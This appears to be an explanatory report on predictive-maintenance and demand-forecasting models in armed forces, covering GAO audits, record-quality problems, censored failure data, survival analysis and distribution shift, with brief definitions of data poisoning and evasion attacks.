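# Brittleness and data poisoning in military logistics and maintenance AI

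## Predictive maintenance and supply forecasting in armed forces

Armed forces use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past examples, to forecast which parts of an aircraft, ship or vehicle will soon fail, so that mechanics can replace them beforehand. They also use it to forecast how many spare parts and other supplies units will request, so that buyers can order them in time. Both kinds of model learn from old records, and can go wrong when the present stops resembling those records or when somebody has tampered with them. A model is brittle if its accuracy drops sharply under conditions only moderately different from those in training. There is little published evidence on how military models respond to changed conditions or tampering, and much of what researchers know comes from civilian machines and simulations.

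The US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems, according to *Military Readiness* (GAO, 2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), Senate testimony for the same agency, reported that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed their fiscal year 2024 goals for the share of time an aircraft should be safe to fly and able to carry out at least one of its missions. Missing or late parts were among the long-standing causes.

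### From sensor readings to a work order

GAO explains four approaches to maintenance using the example of a vehicle tyre. Reactive maintenance means driving until the tyre bursts, perhaps at speed, which could damage the suspension and injure the people inside. Scheduled maintenance, which GAO calls preventive, means replacing the tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Condition-based maintenance means checking the tread and replacing the tyre once it has worn below a limit. Predictive maintenance uses data on the tyre's condition and history to forecast the failure, so that mechanics can replace the tyre before it happens.

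Official usage is looser than this. The US military programme is called Condition-Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+) and includes predictive methods. GAO found the services using at least four other labels for much the same thing. It also noted that predictive maintenance does not always need machine learning, or even new sensors, since many weapon systems already produce usable data.

The forecaster tries to predict a part's remaining useful life, the operating time left before it fails or needs replacing. A pump that will fail at 1,400 hours and has run for 1,150 has a remaining useful life of 250 hours. Nobody knows the failure time in advance, so a model has to estimate it, preferably as a probability distribution rather than a single number.

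The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* describes two ways the US Air Force does predictive maintenance. Enhanced reliability-centred maintenance uses the failure history of a type of component, such as how long a particular type of pump has tended to last. Sensor-based algorithms use readings from an individual aircraft to look for signs that its own pump is getting worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how such information leads to a repair. Sensors on a tanker aircraft record the pressure, temperature and vibration of a fuel pump on every flight. The model compares these readings and the pump's repair history with the records of earlier pumps, both those that failed and those that did not, and estimates a 20 per cent chance of failure within the next 50 flying hours. Suppose a breakdown away from base costs $100,000, because a repair team and a new pump must fly out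 to the aircraft, while a planned replacement at home costs $15,000. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.20 × $100,000 = $20,000 over those 50 hours, which is more than the cost of a planned replacement, so the maintenance controller opens a work order.

By this simple calculation, replacement is worthwhile whenever the forecast probability exceeds 15 per cent. If the model had returned 10 per cent, the pump would have stayed in the aircraft. A modest forecast error can therefore lead maintainers to discard a good pump or to leave in one that fails and strands the aircraft. The forecast also has no effect unless maintainers act on it, and GAO, drawing on an audit by the DOD Inspector General, lists their willingness to do so among the things predictive maintenance depends on. The repair history then records what the mechanic did, but it cannot show when a pump removed in working order would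 have failed.

### From past orders to a purchase

The second family of systems forecasts demand, meaning how many units of an item the forces will request in a coming period. These forecasts matter because predicting that a pump will fail is of limited use if no replacement is in stock.

In February 2026, ExecutiveBiz's *GE Aerospace Secures DLA Contract for J85 Engine Readiness* reported that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts for the services, had hired GE Aerospace to forecast demand for parts for its J85 engine, which powers the Air Force's T-38 training jet. GE Aerospace is to combine data from the Air Force, the agency and its own systems, with the software company Palantir as a partner. The contract runs for seven months, with an option for another four years and five months.

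The arithmetic underneath such a forecast can be quite plain. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that units ordered 48 of a certain engine seal last year while the fleet flew 40,000 hours. That is 1.2 seals per thousand hours. The training plan for next year calls for 50,000 hours, so the expected demand is 1.2 × 50 = 60 seals. If the manufacturer needs a year to deliver, the buyer must cover that whole year from stock and new orders:

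purchase = expected demand + reserve − stock on hand and already on order

The buyer has 20 seals in the warehouse and wants to keep 10 in reserve, so the order is 60 + 10 − 20 = 50. A machine-learning model improves on the fixed rate of 1.2 by varying it with factors that the records show to matter, such as the age of the engines, the base or the season. It still assumes that the relationship between flying and orders will stay the same next year.

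Some systems combine predictive maintenance with supply forecasting. Tagup, a defence software company, announced in July 2026 that a Marine Corps maintenance battalion in California had chosen its product to help decide what to do with broken engines, transmissions and other large assemblies. The battalion can repair an item itself, send it to an outside firm or return it to a depot. The software is meant to forecast demand, repair time and cost from past maintenance and supply data, then recommend one of these options. Tagup says the Marines now make these choices by hand, using historical averages and experience. The announcement gives no results.

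### How a model learns, and what can go wrong

All these models go through the same stages. In training, developers give the software past cases with their outcomes (this pump, with these readings, failed 30 hours later), and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. In deployment, the model predicts outcomes for new cases. Developers later retrain it with the records that have come in since, to keep it up to date, so sensor readings and repair entries collected during deployment become training data.

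Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. An air force might train a model to predict pump life on ten years of flights from cool, paved airfields, then move the squadron to a desert strip. The inputs may move into a range that the old records barely cover, such as higher temperatures. The link between input and outcome may also change, so that a vibration level that used to leave a pump 200 hours of life now leaves it 50 because of the dust. This second change is harder to notice because each reading looks ordinary on its own. In statistical notation, training cases come from a distribution P(x, y), where x is the readings and history and y is the outcome, while cases in use come from a different distribution Q(x, y). Some shift affects every model, but a brittle one loses much of its accuracy even when the shift is moderate.

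Data poisoning is deliberately adding, altering or withholding training data to change what a model learns. If someone with access to repair records entered real pump failures as routine removals, a model trained on those records would learn to treat the warning signs before those failures as harmless. Leaving out true records can work as well as inventing false ones. A mechanic who picks the wrong code by mistake may do the same damage, but this is a data error rather than an attack because it isn't deliberate.

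An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that its prediction is wrong, without changing the training records or the model itself. For example, a false vibration reading can make a worn pump look healthy or a healthy one look worn.

Distribution shift is unintentional, while poisoning and evasion are deliberate attacks. Poisoning alters what the model learns, so the forecasts stay wrong even when new readings are accurate, until somebody finds the bad records and retrains the model without them. Evasion alters the readings the model receives, and the forecasts recover once accurate readings return. An evasion attack can also become poisoning if a false reading is stored and used in the next round of training. All three problems look alike at first from the flight line because each makes the forecasts worse, but staff need to find the cause to choose the right remedy.

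### How far adoption has gone

DOD issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and a firmer instruction in 2007, which required each service to name a single office for the work, fund it and begin wherever it was feasible and worthwhile. Fifteen years later, GAO found limited progress, most of it recent. The services had pilot projects, but GAO reported, citing the Inspector General's June 2022 audit, that they did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

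A lack of hardware was not the main obstacle. The Army began putting sensors on its Apache helicopters in 2005 and had since equipped every Apache and Black Hawk, yet GAO reported that the Army did not regularly use predictive maintenance on any aircraft to replace parts or postpone scheduled work. Some Army officials still considered the practice somewhat experimental. The Air Force started with a few components on its KC-135 tanker in 2019, and the Marine Corps started with ten each of two types of truck in 2020. As of June 2022, the Navy had tested predictive maintenance on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason, where it also studied how the crew responded to the prompts.

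Army and Navy officials gave GAO examples, from the Apache and the F/A-18 fighter, in which a forecast may have prevented an accident. The same review collected much stronger claims from civilian transport, including one airline's claim that more than 95 per cent of its maintenance prompts were valid. The industry reported these figures itself, and the services had none comparable. Their officials acknowledged that their successes came from limited experience and that they generally lacked metrics for judging results.

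GAO made 16 recommendations, asking each of the four services to name a responsible office, write an implementation plan, set measurable goals, and monitor the results. GAO counts nine as carried out. The Navy has completed all four of its recommendations. The Army and the Air Force have each named an office and written a plan, but have not finished the metrics or the monitoring. The Marine Corps has only named an office. As of January 2026, GAO had received no update on the seven that remain open. The Army has said its metrics may come in 2027.

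A military service that does not track how often its maintenance and supply forecasts are correct has no way to notice when they start to fail, whether because of a new climate, a new pattern of use or a corrupted record.

The largest system in regular use appears to be the Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), which the service built with C3.ai. In May 2023 the Air Force made PANDA its system of record, or official tool, for predictive maintenance. Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*, the service's own announcement, reports that by then PANDA served 16 aircraft types and produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts. It doesn't give the period this count covers or the share of alerts that proved right. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says its predictive tools save thousands of maintenance hours a year, but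 it doesn't explain how it reached that figure either. None of this contradicts GAO, since a system can issue many recommendations without mechanics regularly changing parts because of them.

In August 2026, Air Force officials told reporters that most of the service's efforts to use AI in maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. But forecasting software already helped maintain the engines of the T-38 and the C-130 transport, and the F100 fighter engine was to follow. For the F-16, the service was trying out tools that identify the parts most likely to ground the jet. AI tools for the B-52 bomber were due within a year, though the colonel in charge warned that getting reliable answers from decades of old maintenance data was much harder than it sounded.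 Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees acquisition for transport and tanker aircraft, said that "if you're using bad data, you're going to get bad answers" and wanted vendors to explain where their data came from.

Airforce Technology's *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines* reported in October 2026 that the Air Force had extended StandardAero's forecasting tools to the F100-220, which powers more than 175 F-15 fighters. It is the fifth Air Force engine type that the tools cover. The company says the forecasts will inform deployment planning as well as repairs, so an error could also affect which engines the Air Force deploys.

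According to Gazzetta's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI*, a Greek news report, the Marine Corps also chose a developer in October 2026, the American company SteerBridge Strategies, for tools that predict faults in aircraft and helicopters and which parts they will need. The public account is second-hand, and Madata, another Greek outlet, repeats it from Gazzetta. The Corps has not announced the final terms, cost or timetable. Development has drawn on data from the F-35 fighter and the KC-130J transport, and the Corps plans to evaluate the tools at one of its bases in Arizona.

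Gazzetta adds that in April Lieutenant General William Swan named an accuracy of nearly 90 per cent as the benchmark for a useful tool. Nobody has shown that this system reaches it. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy is measured. For example, if two pumps in a hundred fail in a given month, a model that never predicts a failure is right 98 per cent of the time.

The National Center for Manufacturing Sciences (NCMS), a research consortium, lists an earlier project by SteerBridge (as SteerBridge Solutions) with the Marine Corps and the F-35 programme office. The project applied machine learning to parts supply, aiming to make more parts available and shorten the wait for them. According to NCMS, the partners were to put the software to use within Marine Corps logistics in the third phase. In the fourth, they were to analyse a demonstration at the air station in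 Yuma, Arizona, and document, clean and merge the input data to improve the results of the algorithms already delivered.

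## How maintenance and supply records become training data

A maintenance model learns from a training set, a table in which each row is a past case and one column gives the outcome. Mechanics log repairs, clerks order parts and sensors store readings, and developers later build the table from whatever records are available.

*WTNN* (Rives, Lopez and Bousquet, 2025) describes real data from three French military fleets of 5,000, 600 and 400 vehicles. Each row covers a period when a vehicle was available and the period of unavailability that followed. The 37 columns include age, kilometres driven, engine hours, area of use and the number of parts replaced. In most columns, between 10 and 60 per cent of the values are zero. These zeros are genuine, since a parked vehicle drives zero kilometres. Elsewhere, a zero may only mean that nobody entered a value, and the two kinds of zero look identical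 in the table.

### From the workshop to the database

The U.S. Army's *How To* explains to new platoon leaders that a fault must appear on the unit's equipment status report. The report is kept in the Global Combat Support System – Army (GCSS-Army), the service's software for maintenance and supply. Suppose a mechanic finds low fuel pressure, replaces the pump and enters the code for a failed pump. A bench test later shows that the pump works and that a chafed wire caused the low pressure. Unless someone corrects the first entry, the training set will record a pump failure instead of a wiring fault.

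Something similar happened with the generator converter unit, an electrical component of the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter. A Navy review attributed the unit's poor record partly to mechanics removing units in error while looking for wiring faults, according to *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020).

The mechanic may well have mentioned the wire in the free-text box. But a model usually needs categories, so developers use language software to convert the notes, which can introduce errors. For example, software that only counts words can't distinguish "Pump OK, wire chafed" from "wire OK, pump chafed".

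Many records are unusable because entries are missing or wrong. *You Need Clean Data* (2019), Major Amber Coleman's article in the *Marine Corps Gazette*, collects older examples. In a trial on tanks and trucks, analysts could not use about a third of the records because they lacked a serial number, an opening date or a defect code. The maintenance data contained 1,224 tank serial numbers, though the Marine Corps had 397 M1A1 tanks on its supply records at the time. A mistyped serial number splits one vehicle's history in two, so a tank that broke down four times can look like two tanks that broke down twice each. A 2015 thesis on Marine Corps trucks excluded over half of the available data because the mileage was missing.

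Recent Army figures are worse. *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,516 observations from 4,097 bulldozers. About 62 per cent of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies in their data, such as odometer readings that went backwards, and the Army data scientists judged more than 82 per cent of the observations useless. They do not specify the criteria they used.

Sensor readings avoid typing errors but often fail to reach the database. Army officials told GAO that they had too few portable computers to download data from their vehicles, and that obsolete memory cards might limit what aircraft sensors could collect. Navy ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore, while the Navy has increased the frequency of some sensor readings from once an hour to once a second. GAO gives no figures on which readings go missing. The most likely are those from ships and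 vehicles far from a good connection, which may also be the most heavily used.

Developers then have to join records from separate systems. When Marine Corps analysts tried this for the Humvee in 2016, mismatched serial numbers made 42 per cent of the data unusable. In October 2026, the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) was still trying to establish a single authoritative source and standardise inconsistent practices (MeriTalk, 2026). The government lacks some of the detail because DOD has failed to get manufacturers' equipment data written into contracts, according to Shephard Media's *GAO highlights the need for more commercial data and availability improvements*. Mechanics short of spares also take working parts from one aircraft to repair another. The part's hours are then split between two aircraft, and if nobody logs the swap, the records still show the part on the first aircraft.

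### What the reporting rules reward

Some wrong entries are made knowingly. Army mechanics must log the hours they spend on maintenance, and in a typical month more than half of the entries are 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes). Callahan and colleagues compared the entries with the Army's official task times and found that most were under an hour, even for jobs that should take several. Soldiers were probably typing an arbitrary number to satisfy a daily requirement. A few very high entries offset the many tiny ones, so a unit's total can look reasonable, but the errors don't cancel out for a model trained on the individual entries.

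Incentives are a persuasive explanation for inaccurate labour records. The soldiers who enter the hours rarely use them, and tracking them accurately takes time. Commanders must answer every quarter for their unit's utilisation rate, the share of mechanics' time that the records account for. Callahan and colleagues give the standard as 50 per cent for soldiers and 85 per cent for civilians, and say that some units push for 100 per cent whatever the workload. The U.S. Army's *Show Me the Data!* reports that doctrine no longer contains the 50 per cent requirement, and acknowledges that the measure behind it showed only that somebody had filled in a timesheet properly. Dropping the target may improve future entries, but it does not correct the old ones that developers use to build their training sets.

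Callahan and colleagues favor making accurate data entry useful to the person doing it. Their example is an experimental Army system that replaced paper files on aviation mechanics' training and lets mechanics track their own progress. They describe its data as clean but publish no error rate.

Random errors mostly make a model's forecasts less precise, but errors that follow a pattern push them in one direction. Mechanics who skip paperwork when they are busiest create such a pattern. The result is selection bias, which means that the recorded cases do not represent the cases to be predicted. In an invented example, 50 of 500 trucks at home break down in a month, as do 150 of 500 trucks on deployment. The true rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. If usable records survive for 90 per cent of the trucks at home but only 40 per cent of those deployed, the table holds 650 trucks and 105 breakdowns,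 which is 16 per cent. A model could recover the difference between home and deployed trucks if the table had a column for location. Without one, collecting more data in the same way won't help. Someone could produce the same table by deliberately withholding the deployed trucks' records.

### Parts replaced before they failed

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead. Scheduled maintenance removes parts that still work, and predictive maintenance is designed to do the same. The record gives only a minimum life for each of these parts. Statisticians call such a record right-censored because the part's true life is longer than the observed one by an unknown amount. Right-censoring is the dominant kind of censoring in predictive maintenance, according to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining survival models.

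Take 100 pumps. Ten fail, after 300 hours on average. Mechanics replace the other 90 at 500 hours, still working.

A developer who keeps only the pumps with a known failure time gets an average life of 300 hours. That is plainly wrong, since 90 of the 100 pumps ran for at least 500. The customary estimate in US defence testing, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) describes it, divides the total operating time by the number of failures:

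(10 × 300 + 90 × 500) ÷ 10 = 48,000 ÷ 10 = 4,800 hours between failures

Both answers come from the same 100 records, yet the second is 16 times the first. A supply officer who relied on the first would buy pumps in bulk.

The figure of 4,800 hours holds only if the failure rate is constant, so that a pump with 490 hours on it is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. On that assumption, the share of pumps that fail within 500 hours should be 1 − e^(−500/4,800), or about 10 per cent, which matches the records. An average life of 300 hours would imply a share of 81 per cent. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice*, a guide from the Air Force Institute of Technology, warns that the method runs into difficulty when data are few, as they are here with only ten failures. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2,600 to about 10,000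 hours.

Survival analysis is the family of methods designed for such records. Each record holds the part's readings, a time, and a marker δ that equals 1 if the part failed at that time and 0 if it was removed still working. The developer fits a curve S(t), the probability that a part lasts longer than t hours, by choosing the one that makes the full set of records most probable. A failure shows when the part's life ended, while a removal shows only that the part lasted at least that long. With a constant failure rate λ, a failure at time t contributes λe^(−λt) and a removal contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying all 100 contributions gives λ¹⁰e^(−48,000λ), which is largest when λ = 10 ÷ 48,000. The mean life, 1/λ, is again 4,800 hours, so the simple division is survival analysis under the strong assumption of a constant failure rate.

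The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful because pumps wear out. Rives and colleagues use the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with age, and train a neural network to set its two parameters from each vehicle's history. A Weibull curve with a gently rising failure rate (a shape parameter of 1.5) fits the pump figures about as well as the constant rate does. It also has 10 per cent of pumps failing by 500 hours, and those pumps fail at roughly 300 hours on average, but its mean life is about 2,000 hours instead of 4,800. If the fleet manager leaves the pumps in until 1,000 hours, the constant rate predicts that about 10 of every 100 pumps still working at 500 hours will fail in the extra time, and the rising rate predicts about 18. There is no way to tell from the records which is right, because no pump in them ran past 500 hours.

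The Kaplan–Meier estimator works without a chosen curve, by taking the failures in order of time and multiplying together the share of the remaining parts that survived each one. For the pumps it gives 90 per cent survival at 500 hours and no estimate beyond that. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, applied it to fleets that replace every part at a fixed interval as well as after each failure. They proved that the estimates converge on the cheapest interval, and in simulations the method beat the alternatives they tested. They also point out that records from one interval can be used to estimate what every shorter interval would have cost. The same records can't be used this way for longer intervals, so an air force that always changes its pumps at 500 hours will not learn from them whether 700 would have been fine.

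These methods usually assume that a part's removal is unrelated to how close it was to failing. This holds when parts are replaced at a fixed 500 hours, but not when a mechanic pulls a pump because it sounds rough or because a predictive model flagged it. Treating those pumps as ordinary survivors makes the estimated life too long, while counting them all as failures makes it too short, because some were false alarms. Predictive maintenance can also deplete its own training data, since better forecasts that mechanics follow more faithfully leave fewer real failures for training the next model.

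Rives and colleagues reduced censoring to only about 5 per cent of their records by modelling the time between a vehicle's successive spells out of service instead of its whole service life. This approach suits a commander choosing vehicles for a mission, but not a buyer who needs to know how long a gearbox lasts. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) found relatively few studies that explicitly apply survival analysis to predictive maintenance.

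### Part orders and the LMI study

Supply records reflect a machine's condition less directly than maintenance records do. A squadron that uses two seals a month and reorders 24 when the shelf is empty sends the supply system one order a year. If the squadron has run out of money, it may send none.

In January 2020 the consultancy LMI reported on an attempt to work around this for DLA. Posadas and colleagues tested whether the services' own maintenance records, which DLA did not use, would improve its forecasts of part orders. They chose the F/A-18E/F generator converter unit because it was among the components most responsible for grounding the aircraft, and therefore had fuller records than most. Using real military records from 2009 to 2018, they compared seven machine-learning methods with five conventional ones, such as a moving average of past orders. They forecast eight months ahead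 with each method, to allow for DLA's long delivery times, and scored the forecasts against actual orders from April 2017 to November 2018.

The records gave a model very little to learn from. They covered 1,419 parts, most of them ordered on fewer than two days in the decade. Removing the least frequently ordered parts left 487, of which DLA itself forecast 330. Only 11 of those had orders on at least one day in ten. For the rest, a model could score well by predicting zero every time, but such a forecast would not help a buyer.

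Conventional methods gave the best results on most of the 11 busiest parts. According to the report's text, machine learning did best on two parts, but the table shows three. Nearly all the models forecast too few orders. In a separate test, the team had models predict whether there would be any orders on a given day eight months later. The best model identified 17 per cent of the days with orders, and when it predicted an order it was right 44 per cent of the time.

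Posadas and colleagues concluded that the maintenance data alone could not improve on DLA's established models. The evidence is indirect because they never made the planned comparison with DLA's own forecasts. They skipped it because their models had not done well enough to justify it, and because DLA forecast demand at its depots while the LMI records covered orders from operating units. They used the conventional methods as a stand-in for DLA's forecasts, but LMI had tuned those methods on the test period itself, which inflates their scores.

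Predicting repairs worked better than predicting orders. The team forecast the total number of maintenance actions on the generator unit, regardless of which parts they needed. The best machine-learning model predicted about 1,230 actions per four weeks and was off by 137 on average, compared with 200 for the moving average. Repairs were easier to predict mainly because there were far more of them than orders for any one part. With over a thousand repairs a month, every week has a meaningful count, whereas a seal needed in one repair in a thousand is needed about once a month, at no predictable time.

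The result is promising but unfinished, because LMI did not convert the forecast repairs into forecast part orders, which was the goal. That step would have relied on LMI's assumption that each repair uses a constant mix of parts. The accuracy also depended on the training period. The team chose a period that would include an April 2015 shift in the repair trend, and every model did much worse when the training data left it out.

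The study also tested the common suspicion that units order extra parts at the end of a quarter to use up their budgets. Orders rose significantly in the last month of only 3 of the 40 quarters, and chance alone would produce about two at the threshold LMI used. Orders did not surge at the end of the year either, so leftover money does not seem to have distorted the record for this component. A shortage of money is harder to rule out, because it could hold down orders all year without causing a spike, and the records do not identify the orders that budgets constrained.

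Later published work has mostly addressed related problems. In *STRYKER READY*, Platz and Gilbert (2024) forecast the share of an Army battalion's Stryker armoured vehicles that would be fit for use, and Rives and colleagues modelled vehicle availability. Neither forecast orders for individual parts, so LMI's second step remains open. DLA's chief information officer said in October 2026 that some weapon parts take two to five years to obtain, far beyond the eight months that LMI tried to forecast.

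### Which cases developers keep

LMI's cut from 1,419 parts to 11 was reasonable, since two orders are too few to train a useful model. But the results describe only the most frequently ordered parts, less than 1 per cent of the total, and a shortage of a rare part can ground an aircraft just as easily.

Platz and Gilbert began with data from a whole brigade, but its battalions recorded training too differently to combine, so they used data from only one. They also dropped a column for days off because it produced false dips in the forecast. They reported that the resulting model forecast that battalion's readiness well over the one month in which they checked it. This result doesn't show whether the model would work for a neighbouring battalion that keeps its records differently. They planned a longer trial with a different unit.

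The same preference for tidy data affects which equipment gets a model. Navy officials told GAO they started with Arleigh Burke destroyers because those ships had more reliable historical data than others. The Air Force picked the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker partly because the officers or offices responsible for them were keen on the idea. Good results from such trials probably overstate what the same methods would achieve on a ship with patchy records and a reluctant crew.

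Developers also have to decide whether to keep periods that look odd. LMI's software flagged four of them in the weekly repair counts, one lasting seven months. Posadas and colleagues advised keeping them unless someone could confirm that the data were truly abnormal, even though deleting them would have made the training set smoother. The periods probably reflected policy changes and real events, and a model trained without them would be less robust when something similar happened again.

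## Why failure predictions go wrong when equipment is used differently

Even accurate maintenance records cover only the conditions in which mechanics made them. A model trained on flights from home bases can predict failures accurately there for years, then become unreliable within weeks of a deployment. The size of the errors, and whether anyone can correct them, depend on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

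As before, x stands for a model's inputs and y for the outcome, here whether a pump fails within the next 50 flying hours. Statisticians can split the joint distribution of the two in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

P(x) is how common each set of readings is, and P(y) is the overall failure rate. P(y | x), which the model estimates, is the chance of failure given the readings. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, defines three kinds of shift by which of these terms changes.

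In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A squadron's move to a hotter base is an example, if heat shortens a pump's life by as much as it did before. With few hot flights in the old records, the model has to extrapolate and may do so badly.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. As a fleet ages, for example, more pumps may fail while each failing pump gives the same warning signs as before. Suppose 80 per cent of pumps that are about to fail vibrate strongly, as do 5 per cent of healthy ones. If 1 pump in 100 fails in a 50-hour period, a strongly vibrating pump has a 14 per cent chance of failing (0.008 ÷ 0.0575). When the failure rate rises to 3 in 100, that chance becomes 33 per cent, but a model trained on the younger fleet still returns 14 per cent. That is below the 15 per cent threshold for replacement in the earlier fuel-pump example, so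 mechanics would leave in a pump they should replace. Once developers know the new failure rate, they can correct for label shift fairly easily by multiplying the model's odds of failure by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, here about 3.06.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Desert dust can cause this, as in the earlier pump example, and so can a redesign. Suppose a manufacturer changes a bearing so that it runs more quietly. The new bearing reaches a given level of vibration only when it is much closer to failing, and an alarm based on the inputs alone might never go off. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Developers need outcomes from the new bearing to discover the problem, and it may take 200 flying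 hours to find out whether a 200-hour forecast was right. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate a model's accuracy for cases whose outcomes are still unknown.

Real equipment does not fit neatly into these categories. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), whether P(x) or P(y) changes depends mostly on whether x is assumed to cause y or y to cause x. A pump's record may contain both heat, which causes failure, and vibration, which a failing bearing causes. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) found covariate and label shift together in real data from civilian chip-making, where ageing equipment changes the data gradually and maintenance can change them abruptly.

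The kind of shift also depends on which inputs the model has. If the records include dust exposure, moving equipment to a desert may cause only covariate shift. If they don't, equipment with the same readings now fails sooner, which is concept shift.

### A part that wears twice as fast

An invented example shows how much the inputs matter. A part fails when its wear reaches 10 units. In training it wears 1 unit per 100 hours, so it lasts 1,000 hours. In the desert it wears 2 units per 100 hours and lasts 500. With w for the present wear and r for the wear per hour,

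remaining life = (10 − w) ÷ r

After 400 hours in the desert, the part's wear is 8. It fails at 10, so at the desert rate of 0.02 per hour it has 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100 hours left. A model that uses only age subtracts 400 from the usual 1,000 hours and predicts 600. A model that uses measured wear but the usual rate of 0.01 per hour predicts 2 ÷ 0.01 = 200 hours.

| Desert hours flown | Wear | True hours left | Forecast from age | Forecast from wear at the old rate |
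|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 400 | 900 | 800 |
| 250 | 5 | 250 | 750 | 500 |
| 400 | 8 | 100 | 600 | 200 |
| 480 | 9.6 | 20 | 520 | 40 |

The forecast based on age is 500 hours too long throughout. The forecast based on wear is always double the true remaining life, so its error shrinks as the part approaches failure. Condition sensors measure the damage already done, but not how fast the rest will follow. That may be good enough for a mechanic deciding whether to change the part this week. It is much less useful to a buyer who has to order the replacement months ahead, because at 100 hours the wear forecast is barely better than the age forecast.

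A third model could estimate the wear rate from the part itself. Eight units in 400 hours is 2 units per 100 hours, which correctly predicts 100 hours left. Adding the rate as an input makes the formula the same at home and in the desert, which turns concept shift into covariate shift. This is an improvement, but a machine-learning model trained only on rates near 1 may still extrapolate poorly to 2.

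The wear rate also has to come from recent use. A part that spent 300 hours at home and then 100 in the desert has a wear of 5. Its average rate over its whole life is 1.25 units per 100 hours, which gives a forecast of 400 hours left when it actually has 250. Using only the last 100 hours gives the right answer, but it relies on fewer readings, so measurement noise matters more. Even a correct rate gives a wrong forecast if the failure point changes. If dust makes the part fail at a wear of 9 rather than 10, a part at 8 has 50 hours left instead of 100.

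### Military engines that wore out early

Some military engines have lasted much less time on deployment than expected. From October 2007 to April 2009, three Marine squadrons in turn flew the same 12 MV-22 Ospreys, which take off like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes, from a base in Iraq. The programme had estimated that an engine would last 500 to 600 flying hours before replacement. GAO found that the squadrons' engines lasted an average of 304, 355 and 384 hours, though the last figure covers only part of a deployment. Thirteen components made up over half of the spares that mechanics requested but the base did not have. These components lasted on average less than 30 per cent of their expected life. Two blade fairings reached only 1 per cent, while one actuator slightly outlasted its estimate.

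These figures don't isolate the effect of the desert. GAO compared how long the parts lasted there with estimates, not with how long the same parts lasted at home, and some of the estimates may have been too optimistic for any location. In March 2008 the programme's director told reporters that the engines were not lasting as long as their maker, Rolls-Royce, had first forecast, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *V-22 Engine Sustainment in Question*. GAO also chose the 13 components because shortages of them kept aircraft from flying, so they were bound to look worse than a typical part.

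The environmental cause is clearer for the F-35 fighter. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2022) explains that dusty or sandy conditions and higher running temperatures made the heat-resistant coating on the engine's turbine blades break down early. Squadrons removed engines for unscheduled repairs more often than expected. At the end of 2020, 20 of about 400 aircraft could not fly because they needed engine repairs.

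Pratt & Whitney, the engine's maker, had redesigned the coating and expected it to resist corrosion better, but Informa Markets (2021) reported that it degraded faster in the sandy air of the Persian Gulf. The company adopted another coating in spring 2020, and about a quarter of the engines had it by October 2021. An engine's workload also matters. GAO later reported that the F-35's overtasked cooling system makes the engine run beyond its design parameters. The extra heat shortens the engine's life and adds $38 billion in maintenance costs.

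The sources do not attribute any of these early failures to a machine-learning forecast. There appears to be no public case of a fielded military model losing accuracy because its equipment was used differently. This is only weak reassurance, because GAO found in 2022 that there were no firm plans to measure results.

### Airline compressors

The closest published test on real aircraft is a civilian one, *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (Zhang, Prakash and Tang, 2026), which used records of 18 air compressors that supply airliner cabins and anti-icing systems. The researchers tracked each compressor's surge margin, which measures how far it is from the point where the airflow becomes unstable. The margin falls over thousands of flying hours as the blades wear, but it varies about as much with operating conditions. They therefore used only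 readings from climb and cruise and averaged them over many flights.

They trained a model on two compressors from one aircraft, which had lasted about 6,300 and 6,900 hours. They then tested it on three other compressors, before and after correcting for differences in lifespan.

| Test compressor | Lifespan (hours) | Average error before correction (hours) | Average error after correction (hours) |
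|---|---|---|---|
| Different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 245 |
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,222 |
| Different aircraft, different position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 1,149 |

The model's accuracy fell little on another aircraft when the compressor had a similar lifespan to those in the training data. The errors were large for the two compressors that lasted much longer. Zhang and colleagues traced these errors to one input, which expressed flying time on a scale suited to the training compressors. Late in the longer-lasting compressors' lives, this input reached values that were absent from the training data. For the compressor that lasted 11,300 hours, leaving this input out reduced the error to 1,730 hours. The problem resembles that of the age-only forecast in the desert example, except that here the new parts lasted longer than the old ones.

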